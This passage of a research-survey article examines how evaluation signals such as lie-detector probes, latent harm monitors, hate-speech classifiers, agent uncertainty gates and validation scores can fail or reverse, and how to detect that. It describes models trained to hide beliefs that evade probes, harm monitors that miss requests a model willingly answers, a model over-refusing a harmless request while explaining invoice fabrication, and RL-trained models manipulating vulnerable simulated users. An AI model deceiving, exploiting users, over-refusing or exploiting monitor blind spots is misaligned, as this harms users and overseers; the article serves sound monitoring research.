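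As in the game, the activations usually contained the information even when a probe scored poorly. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes directly on each test set, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Yoo and Skapars also trained probes on the test sets and got 0.869 to 0.950. In another test, Yoo and Skapars kept the training data from role-playing but restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 directions in the activations, selected using labelled test examples. This raised the score on Insider Trading Report from 0.706 to 0.929, and on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.832.

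The similarity between training and test data also matters. Four of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes scored above 0.95 on one test set, AI Liar, but none scored above 0.706 on the other, Roleplaying. In AI Liar, as in their training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical replies and differ only in the system prompt, so a classifier that used only the prompt's wording might do well there. In Roleplaying, the prompt is the same and the replies differ. Larger models may also help, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

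The evidence is less encouraging for models that learned to deceive through training. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 outside the training domain, even though the training never optimised against the probe. The standard deviation was 0.261, so large that some results must have been above chance (0.5).

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. When models lied on instruction, the more capable ones were easier to catch. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained models. A language model that read these models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

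Probes can also fail when a model adopts a persona. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 replies from models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts. A training set with both plain and negated statements meets that requirement for the word "not", but doesn't test the probe on personas.

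## Do harm monitors, agents' confidence signals and validation scores reverse too?

A harm monitor, like a truth probe, can track a property that usually accompanies the one it is meant to detect. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so on ordinary data a request's harmfulness correlates with the model's tendency to refuse it. A monitor that reads the model's activations may track either one.

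### Judgement and plan in a harm score

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write a monitor's score for a prompt *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *a*·*J*(*x*) + *b*·*P*(*x*) + ε.

*J* is the model's judgement of how harmful the request is, *P* represents its plan and increases with the probability that it will refuse, and ε is noise. Suppose *J* and *P* both range from 0 to 1, and the plan carries most of the weight in the score, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8.

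| Request | Judgement | Plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model would answer it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Harmless, but the model would refuse it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

The harmless request scores higher. With these values of *J* and *P*, that happens whenever *b* is larger than *a*.

Reversing a whole test set takes far more than a few such pairs. If a monitor reads only the plan, and the plan is just a yes or no, its AUROC is ½ + ½(*h* − *f*), where *h* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and *f* is the share of harmless ones it refuses. The AUROC falls below 0.5 only if the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

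Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open models on 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. Some gave a respectable justification for a harmful request, and others used violent words in a harmless instruction. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.64 by the formula. The refusal rate for harmful requests with a persuasive justification was 4.7%, so refusal was no better than chance at distinguishing them from harmless prompts.

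The researchers studied Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. They applied it at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last formatting token before the reply. To test whether each score followed the model's judgement or its plan, they took pairs of models and looked at prompts that only one of the two refused, so the models' refusal labels were opposites. If the two models' monitors gave every prompt the same score, their AUROCs for predicting their own model's refusals would sum to exactly 1, for the same reason as the two labels in Jayabahu's game. The median sum exceeded 1 by 0.04 at the end of the instruction and by 0.23 just before the reply. When the score was instead the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, the sum exceeded 1 by 0.45. The early score therefore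 mostly reflects judgement, while the later one reflects much more of the plan.

The table shows how well each monitor detected harm in the reworded prompts. For the last column, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

| | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
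| The model's own refusals | | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 0.81 | 40% |

On ordinary prompts, Latent Guard's AUROC was at least 0.998. The rewording weakened it badly but did not reverse it. Its lowest AUROC across the 15 models, measured at the end of the instruction, was 0.54, and guessing gives 0.5. It also did not reverse when harmful and harmless requests had the same kind of jailbreak wrapping. Its miss rate on the harmful requests plus its false-positive rate on the harmless ones was between 0.78 and 0.96, where guessing gives 1 and a reversed monitor would exceed 1.

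Latent Guard did reverse on individual pairs of requests. Gemma-3-12B refused to list synonyms for "happy" that a user could "murder" in an essay, but explained how people fabricate invoices when the user claimed to be preventing fraud. Just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged the essay request and passed the invoice request. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate particular patterns, so they don't show how common such pairs are.

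They tried monitors built from 38 combinations of method, training data and position, and every one that clearly caught more harm than the model's refusals also closely followed the model's own decision to answer or refuse. Such a monitor is of little use as an independent check because it fails on exactly the requests that the model is fully willing to answer. Its advantage over refusal may also be partly an artefact of how the researchers counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and in an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

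Another problem is that a harmful request need not produce a harmful reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), at least 93% of seven models' replies to malicious prompts were safe. When existing safety classifiers flagged an exchange, they were right about the reply at most half the time. The classifiers were imprecise but not reversed, since only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful reply from any model and random flags would have been right far less often.

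### Harmless text that looks hateful

Contrast tests compare harmful text with harmless text that shares its wording. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers, including statements that negate or denounce hate. It covers two classifiers based on the language model BERT and two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of each kind of statement that the classifiers flagged as hateful.

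| Classifier | Hateful: "[group] lives do not matter" | Harmless: "No [group] deserves to die" | Hateful: "[group] are scum" | Harmless: denunciations that quote hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT model 1 | 85.0% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 73.4% |
| BERT model 2 | 60.7% | 88.0% | 80.7% | 67.1% |
| Perspective | 96.4% | 96.2% | 98.6% | 84.4% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 20.2% |

Perspective flagged direct hate more often than the denunciations, so its signal did not reverse. It got only 15.6% of the denunciations right, but its accuracy averaged 57% across the two kinds of statement. Most of its errors came from flagging nearly everything that contained hateful wording.

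Two average accuracies are clearly below 50%. BERT model 2 averaged 36% because it flagged harmless negations more often than hateful ones, and SiftNinja averaged 45% because it flagged denunciations twice as often as the hate itself. These accuracies were measured at a single threshold, so they suggest a reversed ranking but don't prove one.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the underlying difficulty as distinguishing the use of hateful words from their mention. Training can help. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) trained classifiers on examples that people had written to fool earlier versions. The final classifier correctly labeled 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 48% for Perspective. The training examples exploited weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests, so the test wasn't fully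 independent.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services in 2024, provides more recent evidence of a reversed ranking. For each targeted group, it used a test set in which half the statements concerned that group and half came from the dataset as a whole. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts, Google's service had an AUROC of 0.31 for the set about Jews and 0.42 for the one about Muslims, while OpenAI's scored 0.93 on both.

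A general tendency to score statements about a group too high wouldn't normally produce such numbers. It would make harmless statements about Jews outscore hateful ones about other people, but it would also make hateful statements about Jews outscore harmless ones about others. These two effects roughly offset each other. Google's service must therefore have ranked many pairs backwards for some other reason, which the audit didn't find. When the auditors swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, Google's scores showed no large bias against Muslims.

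Newer safety classifiers handle some alarming wording well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. The worst, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. A classifier that never flags anything would score perfectly on this test, so judging these classifiers also requires results on real attacks.

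### Uncertainty and the value of more computation

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching for evidence or clicking through a website. At each step, it can try several actions and compare the results before committing to one. These trial runs, called rollouts, take a lot of computation, so many systems use a gate that runs them only when the model seems uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is token entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

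Such a gate assumes that rollouts help more when entropy is higher. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested this in six environments. They defined the utility of rollouts at a given step as

*U* = E[final reward | the action chosen by rollouts] − E[final reward | the agent's usual action].

The signal's direction is the sign of the Spearman (rank) correlation between entropy and *U*. The table gives that correlation for three base models. The last column shows how many percentage points Qwen3-4B's success rate fell when the researchers reversed all the weights of a gate that had learned the right direction.

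| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Loss from reversed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 | 37.0 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 | 36.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 | 23.2 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 | 2.5 |
| TWExpress (text games) | −0.290 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.8 |
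| Plancraft (crafting plans) | −0.016 | 0.000 | −0.176 | 2.8 |

WebShop was the only benchmark where the correlation had the same clear direction for all three models. In FEVER, changing the base model from Phi-3.5 to Llama-3.1 turned a weak negative correlation into a fairly strong positive one. Differences in the scale of the models' entropies can't explain this, because the Spearman correlation depends only on rank order.

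Li and colleagues argue that a reversed gate is worse than never using rollouts, because it selects the steps where they do harm. This is true in FEVER, where the reversed gate succeeded 13.0% of the time and the agent without rollouts 37.0%. But on HotpotQA the reversed gate reached 58.2%, above the 49.0% without rollouts. Running rollouts at every step reached 97.0% there, so the 37-point loss from reversing the gate probably came mostly from withholding useful rollouts. In Plancraft, even the correctly directed gate scored 23.3%, below the 29.8% without rollouts. Reversing that gate lost little, which shows only that its direction hardly mattered.

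### Why the direction changes, and how to learn it

Li and colleagues explain the reversals by a mixture of two kinds of situation. Sometimes an agent is uncertain because it has several reasonable options, and rollouts help it compare them. Sometimes it lacks the evidence it needs, and rollouts only build on a bad starting point. If utility rises with entropy at rate β in the choice situations and falls at rate α in the others, the overall relation is roughly

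β − (α + β)*p*,

where *p* is the share of situations unsuited to rollouts. With β = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the sign changes when *p* passes 37.5%. The share depends on the base model as well as the task, because a model that already knows a fact doesn't need to look it up. This is the Simpson's paradox of the easy and hard tasks again.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. It predicts that the correlation should fall during an episode, as the agent settles the choices it can, and on HotpotQA it fell from −0.176 in early steps to −0.437 in later ones. When the researchers gave the agent the correct evidence, the correlation rose from −0.041 to +0.311, as predicted. But when they restricted the evidence, which should have lowered the correlation, it rose to +0.119. The starting value of −0.041 is also far from the −0.327 that the paper reports elsewhere for the same model and task, so these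 correlations may depend heavily on the sample.

A developer can learn the direction from data even if the explanation is wrong. The researchers' method, DIAL, decides at random at each step whether to test rollouts. In each test, it copies the current state, carries out both the rollouts' choice and the agent's usual action, and records which did better. Testing only when the model is uncertain would leave out the low-entropy steps needed to estimate the direction.

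DIAL then fits a logistic regression that predicts from a few features whether rollouts will help. The features include entropy, the number of steps so far and the number of available actions, and another language model suggests more for each task. A penalty sets the weights of uninformative features to zero, and the sign of each remaining weight shows whether a higher value of that feature raises or lowers the predicted chance that rollouts will help. DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of the 18 combinations of environment and base model. The comparison doesn't count the initial data collection, which a developer has to repeat for every new combination.

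### Choosing a model by its validation score

Developers often train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, held out from the same source as the training data. Here each case is a model, the signal is its validation accuracy, and the target is its accuracy on data from a different source.

The two usually rise together. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line", because a plot with one point per model is close to a straight line after a suitable transformation. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the condition is that

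Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy) − *a*·Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data)

stays close to zero for every model. A positive *a* means that better-validated models also do better on the new data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where *a* would be negative. Using Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, they retrained the last layer of ten networks many times, varying the random seed and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Within most of the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. A training method that pushes models to rely on different features produced a wider range of models and made the trade-off obvious. The researchers also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

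An example shows why the best validated model can be a bad choice. Suppose a core feature gives the right diagnosis in 80% of cases everywhere, while a shortcut, such as a hospital's staining, gives it in 90% of validation cases but only 50% at a new hospital. A model that uses the shortcut for a share λ of cases and the core feature for the rest has an accuracy of

80 + 10λ percent on validation data, and

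80 − 30λ percent at the new hospital.

As λ rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the model's validation accuracy rises from 80% to 85% to 90%, but its accuracy at the new hospital falls from 80% to 65% to 50%. Choosing the model with the highest validation score therefore picks the least accurate of the three at the new hospital.

This reversal needs a much weaker shift than the ones in reward models and probes. The shortcut only has to be better than the core feature on the validation data and worse at the new hospital, even if it doesn't tend to predict the wrong label there. None of the three models does worse than guessing, yet their validation scores rank them in exactly the wrong order. That would explain an inverse relation on Camelyon17, where staining probably just stops being informative.

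Earlier studies missed the inverse relation partly because of which models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the relation disappeared. These models had nearly the same validation accuracy but widely varying accuracy on the new hospital, so picking one by validation score would be close to picking at random.

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, deliberately built a test set on which classifiers that are more accurate overall score lower. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and searched a related collection for images that the classifiers got wrong more often as they improved overall. They kept the 100 most extreme images in each category as a new test set, CIFAR-10-Neg. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy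 on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. The same happened with a network design that they had not used to choose the images. For networks first trained on a much larger image collection, accuracy on the two sets rose together, so the inverse relation depends on the models as well as the images.

CIFAR-10-Neg is small, and its makers chose its examples to show the effect. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much larger subsets of standard test sets with the same property. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an algorithm to search for the examples that minimized the correlation between validation and test accuracy.

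| Test set | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | +0.86 | −0.60 | 77% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | +0.89 | −0.77 | 16% |

About half of a test set of toxic comments also showed an inverse relation, but among sketches of objects, the largest subset that showed one was only 6%.

Validation accuracy can have a negative relation to accuracy on 77% of the X-rays and a strong positive one to accuracy on the whole set, because accuracy on the other 23% can vary more. Ignoring the transformation, if accuracy on the 77% falls by one point for each extra point of validation accuracy, overall accuracy still rises as long as accuracy on the rest gains more than 3.35 points.

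An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so ordinary difficulty doesn't explain the result. The X-ray subset also made some medical sense, because models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disease of the membrane around the lungs). A hospital with many such patients could be better off with a model that had a lower validation score.

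Methods that estimate accuracy on new data without labels don't reliably solve this. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the groups in a dataset differ by a strong spurious correlation. Validation scores are also least trustworthy in those cases.

### When larger models are safer, and when they aren't

Developers also choose between models by size or by scores on safety benchmarks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested whether either predicts what happens when reinforcement learning rewards harmful behaviour. The researchers trained 11 chat models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) to satisfy users simulated by another language model. Half of the users gave high ratings for short-sighted reasons, such as wanting approval to start smoking. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated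 these users than the others, and used the largest gap during training.

| Environment | Correlation of model size with harmful exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy Talk (a life coach for users with ongoing problems) | −0.84 |
| Action Advice (a general chatbot for users considering something harmful) | +0.81 |
| Political questions (agreeing with the user's ideology) | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches and more harmful as general chatbots, although the two tasks are similar. To find the cause, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist removed the positive correlation between model size and harm. The correlation came close to the negative correlation in Therapy Talk only after they also stated the users' vulnerabilities in the prompt and removed the differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem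 better at acting on an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also better at detecting from a user's tone that flattery will work.

Model size itself probably didn't protect users in Therapy Talk. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no chat or safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The study relies on simulated users, and its largest model is small by current standards, so the correlations may not extend to frontier models.

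Most of the seven safety benchmarks predicted little. A sycophancy benchmark worked well in Action Advice, where models with safer scores exploited users less (−0.87), but not in Therapy Talk (+0.31, not statistically significant). For a discrimination benchmark, the relationship changed sign, with safer scores going with less exploitation in Therapy Talk (−0.64) but more on political questions (+0.65). Both results are statistically significant, but chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 21 combinations of benchmark and environment.

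Testing the models before reinforcement learning wouldn't have revealed the reversal by size. Before training, larger models tended to exploit users slightly less in all three environments, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.54, none statistically significant. After training, the correlation was strongly positive in two of the three.

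## How can a reversal be detected?

Researchers found the reversals described so far because they had cases with known answers. A developer whose signal is already in use usually has no such answers for the new data. Detecting a reversal from the inputs and scores alone is impossible without further assumptions.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 new pairs of answers. Each pair contains a long explanation and a short instruction, and the explanation usually scores higher. In one case, the users are students, who prefer the higher-scoring answer in 80% of pairs. In the other, they are technicians in a hurry, whose preferences are the opposite of the students' in every pair, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 20%. The prompts, answers, activations and scores are identical in both cases.

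Anything a developer computes from the unlabelled data is then also the same for both groups, including the average score, the distance from the training data and the agreement between several copies of the reward model. Let φ be the probability that a detector raises an alarm on these data. It gives a false alarm with probability φ among the students and misses the reversal with probability 1 − φ among the technicians. The two error rates add up to 1, so no detector that uses only these data can do better than a coin toss.

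Knowing how common the target is doesn't show whether a signal has reversed. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful, they could be the 100 that a monitor scores highest or the 100 it scores lowest. Drift detectors, which measure how much new inputs differ from old ones, can give a developer a reason to collect labels. But inputs can change a lot without a reversal, and a signal can reverse while the inputs look the same if users start wanting something else.

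Some labels can't vary in this way. Paris is in France in every world, and a person who knows that can tell which world they are in. But that knowledge works as a label, and the unlabelled statistics contain no labels. Yin and colleagues trace the surrogate paradox in medicine partly to a similar gap, the missing primary outcome.

### Assumptions that break the tie

| Assumption | What a developer can then do | How it can fail |
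|---|---|---|
| The same input has the same target value as before | Reweight old labelled cases to match the new inputs | Some new inputs have no old counterpart |
| Positive and negative cases each score as they did before | Keep the old AUROC | The shift changes what positive cases look like |
| A second signal beats chance, and its errors are unrelated to the first signal's | Use the sign of the covariance between the two | Both signals reward the same shortcut |
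| The signal still responds to target and shortcut with the same weights | Infer the relation between target and shortcut from average scores | Another shortcut has changed too |

The first assumption is usually called covariate shift. Hsiao and colleagues contrast it with concept shift, in which the relation itself changes, as it does between the students and the technicians.

For the second signal, let *p* be the share of good cases, and let δ and δ′ be the two signals' average scores for good cases minus their averages for bad ones. If the scores are uncorrelated among good cases and among bad cases, then

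Cov(*s*, *s*′) = *p*(1 − *p*)δδ′.

When δ′ is positive, the covariance should have the same sign as δ. Suppose half the cases are good, δ′ is 1 and the first signal has reversed, with δ = −0.4. The covariance should then be −0.1. But if both signals also reward length, and this adds 0.2 to their covariance, the total is +0.1 and the reversal goes undetected. Two reward models trained on similar preference data could easily have this problem.

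The last row of the table works for the earlier signal, which gives the target a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 2. Suppose the shortcut is length, with long answers coded +1 and short ones −1. When length agreed with quality in 80% of cases, long answers averaged 2.6 points. If long answers now average 1.2 and short ones −1.2, only 10% of the long answers are good, and the signal has reversed. This calculation requires no new labels, but it attributes the whole change to length. The averages could be the same if long answers had instead lost some other feature that the signal rewards and short ones had gained it.

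### Which relations carry over?

Causal graphs can express such assumptions. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) uses selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with an added marker pointing to each variable that may behave differently in the two populations being compared. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) explains that the markers represent unobserved factors that could cause these differences. The most important assumption is that a variable without a marker depends on its causes in the same way in both populations.

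An effect is transportable if researchers can calculate it for the new population from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a test for this. Researchers write the effect using "do", which means setting a variable instead of merely observing it, and then rewrite the expression with the rules of the do-calculus. The effect is transportable if the markers for differences between the populations end up only in terms without a "do", because observations can supply those terms.

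Suppose a developer has compared an old and an updated model in a randomised trial and now moves to a customer who sends more programming questions:

update → quality ← prompt type ← difference

The updated model's answers were 0.4 points better on casual prompts and 0.1 points better on programming prompts. If a share *p* of the new prompts are about programming and the rest are casual, the average effect is 0.4(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*. This is positive for every *p*, so the sign does not reverse, and the developer needs only unlabelled prompts to estimate the size of the effect.

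A transportable effect can still change sign. If the update had made programming answers 0.2 points worse, the same formula would give 0.4 − 0.6*p*, which is negative when more than two thirds of the prompts are about programming. The developer could predict this reversal without grading any new answers.

Now suppose that the new customer's staff also judge answers by different standards:

update → quality ← prompt type

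difference → quality

Perhaps the update made answers longer, which the original users liked and the new ones don't. As in the case of the students and the technicians, the effect could be +0.4 or −0.4, and ungraded prompts and answers can't show which, however many there are.

The diagram also shows when reweighting is a mistake. In one example from *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, two populations have the same age distribution, but a measured variable depends on age differently in each. The effect carries over unchanged, so reweighting by that variable would introduce an error. Something similar happens if a company updates its topic classifier and more prompts get labeled "programming" even though the prompts themselves haven't changed.

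A developer who draws these diagrams has to know where the differences are. Many will be unsure whether to add an arrow into quality, and in that case they need labels.

### How many labels are enough?

A random signal will score about 50% on *n* independent pairs, with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. An accuracy that differs from 50% by δ is therefore two standard errors from 50% when *n* = 1/δ². For an accuracy of 40%, reaching that distance takes 100 pairs.

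With exactly that many pairs, a signal whose true accuracy is 40% would score above the two-standard-error line by chance about half the time, and the reversal would be missed. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many pairs.

| True accuracy | Pairs for two standard errors | Pairs for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2,500 | about 5,000 |
| 45% | 400 | about 800 |
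| 40% | 100 | about 200 |
| 30% | 25 | about 50 |

A strong reversal can be detected from a few labelled examples. If a probe's scores were random, the chance of it scoring five true statements below all of five false ones would be 1 in 252. A handful of rival rounds would have revealed Jayabahu's reversal, where the AUROC was 0.006.

Reversals are harder to detect in harm monitors because harmful cases are rare. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, an AUROC of 0.40 is two standard errors below chance at about 67 of each. With only ten harmful transcripts, the AUROC has to be below about 0.32 to meet the same threshold, and adding more harmless ones barely helps. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 random ones to find ten. The sample must include low-scoring transcripts as well as high-scoring ones, because a reversed monitor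 gives harmful transcripts low scores.

A strong language model can reduce the number of human labels needed. Hsiao and colleagues describe prediction-powered inference, which computes an estimate from a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases and corrects it by the average error on a few labelled ones. If a judge model and human graders disagree on 10% of pairs, the correction has a variance of at most about 0.1 per pair, compared with 0.25 for the accuracy of a signal that performs at chance, so roughly 40 human labels give the same precision as 100 would without the model. The labelled pairs have to come from the new data, because otherwise the correction can be wrong in the same way as the signal.

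### Below 50% on TASTE

*TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how easily a small test can suggest a reversal. It asked language models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time.

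The models scored between about 41% and 60%. For 92 independent pairs, two standard errors equal 10.4 points, so a guessing model would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues therefore describe 41% as no better than chance. If all 19 models they tested had guessed independently, there would have been about a one in three chance that at least one scored below that range.

The real band is wider because the pairs aren't independent. The 92 pairs come from 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. A model that misjudges one such proposal could lose ten pairs, or 11 points. If the benchmark carries as much information as 50 independent pairs, which is only a guess, the band is ±14 points. Resampling whole proposals instead of pairs would give a better estimate of the band.

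Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. A score somewhat under 50% on this benchmark is not by itself a reversal. Even with a score under 40%, the model would need testing on new proposals before anyone flipped its verdicts. Scores also depend on settings. Fable 5, the best model in the original study, scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the highest.

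Label errors also make reversals harder to detect. If a random share *e* of labels is wrong, a signal with a true accuracy of *a* has a measured accuracy of *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. Two graders who each err 13% of the time agree on about 77% of pairs. At that error rate, a true accuracy of 30% is measured as 35%, and a perfectly reversed signal scores 13%. Detecting a given reversal takes nearly twice as many pairs as it would with error-free labels.

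### Results for each group

The 60% for Fable 5 is an average over two kinds of pair whose results look very different. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different research questions, and the model got 69% right, or about 51 pairs. In the other 18, the proposals answered the same question. Since 60% of 92 is about 55, the model got only about four of these 18 right, or about 23%, if both figures come from the same runs. A guessing model would do this badly 1.5% of the time.

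Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. The models focused on how well a proposal answered the question, even though their instructions told them not to. The question seemed to determine the models' written justifications in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. This is better evidence than the low score alone because the researchers changed the suspected shortcut. But 18 pairs is a very small sample, and the pairs share proposals.

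Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a signal performs at chance in 20 independent groups, there is a 37% chance that it will score at least two standard errors below 50% in one or more of them. A developer should therefore choose the groups in advance and confirm any surprising result on new cases.

The choice of groups can create a reversal. Suppose two monitors are right in 90% and 80% of cases, with independent errors, and reviewers read only the cases where the two disagree. The first monitor alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, and the second alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The second monitor is therefore right in only 8/26 = 31% of the disagreements, so it looks reversed even though it is right in 80% of all cases. Disagreement is a collider because it depends on both the monitors' scores and the target, as with the escalated transcripts described earlier.

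Groups based on a prompt's topic, language or length are usually safe to use, since these are fixed before anyone scores or grades the answer. User complaints, escalations and disagreements between monitors come afterwards, so a developer who reports results for groups based on them should also report results for a random sample of all cases.

### Crossed test sets

Group results can show where a signal fails, but often not which feature causes the failure. A crossed test set can help identify that feature. It contains every combination of the target and a suspected shortcut in equal numbers, as RM-Bench does for correctness and style. A crossed set for length would have long and short good answers, and long and short bad ones. Comparing accuracy on pairs where the shortcut and target agree with accuracy on pairs where they disagree then distinguishes several kinds of signal.

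| Accuracy where they agree | Accuracy where they disagree | What the signal mostly follows |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | The target |
| 70% | 66% | The target, weakly |
| 95% | 8% | The shortcut |
| 8% | 95% | The opposite of the shortcut |
| 8% | 5% | The opposite of the target |

The third and fourth signals both average about 50%, so the average alone would make them look merely uninformative.

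The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of shortcuts, and ten yes-or-no shortcuts with a yes-or-no target give 2,048. Researchers can instead assign each shortcut at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether a language model lengthens or shortens each answer. With 400 cases, the correlation between any one shortcut and the target will usually be within 0.1 of zero, and a regression can estimate how much weight the signal gives to each shortcut. Researchers should check that the rewriting doesn't alter the quality of the answers or leave traces that affect the signal.

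A crossed set also doesn't show how accurate a signal will be in use, because real data contain the combinations in different proportions. If the shortcut agrees with the target in a share *m* of real pairs, the third signal's accuracy is 95*m* + 8(1 − *m*) percent, which is below 50% when *m* is below about 48%. And a crossed set covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of, which becomes a bigger problem once developers have trained the signal to ignore those shortcuts.

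### What the wording alone can do

A probe's reversal may not reveal anything about the language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared published probes with baseline classifiers that use only the short sequences of words and letters in each statement, not a language model's activations. The truth probes, by Marks and Tegmark, use the activations of two Llama-2 models. The table shows accuracy, with chance at 0.50.

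| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Translations, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The wording-only classifier has no information about where any city is, yet it scored well below chance on negated statements. Garg attributes this to memorisation. The negated set repeats every city-country pair from the training set with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that had memorised some of the pairs got those wrong. A linear version memorised almost nothing and scored 0.47.

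In the number statements, wording is a stronger cue to whether a statement is true. A classifier that used only the wording got 99% of "larger than" statements right when it was trained on other "larger than" statements, presumably because those that start with a large number tend to be true. The same classifier got all the "smaller than" statements wrong, where starting with a large number tends to make a statement false.

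A classifier that has no information about cities scores about the same as the 70B probe's 0.37 on negated cities, so the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents truth backwards. The similar scores don't show that the probe relies on the wording either, because different causes can produce them. Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance results came from subjects left out of training, so memorised pairs can't explain them. In the last two rows, where the wording is useless, the probes' high scores are good evidence that the activations contain information about truth.

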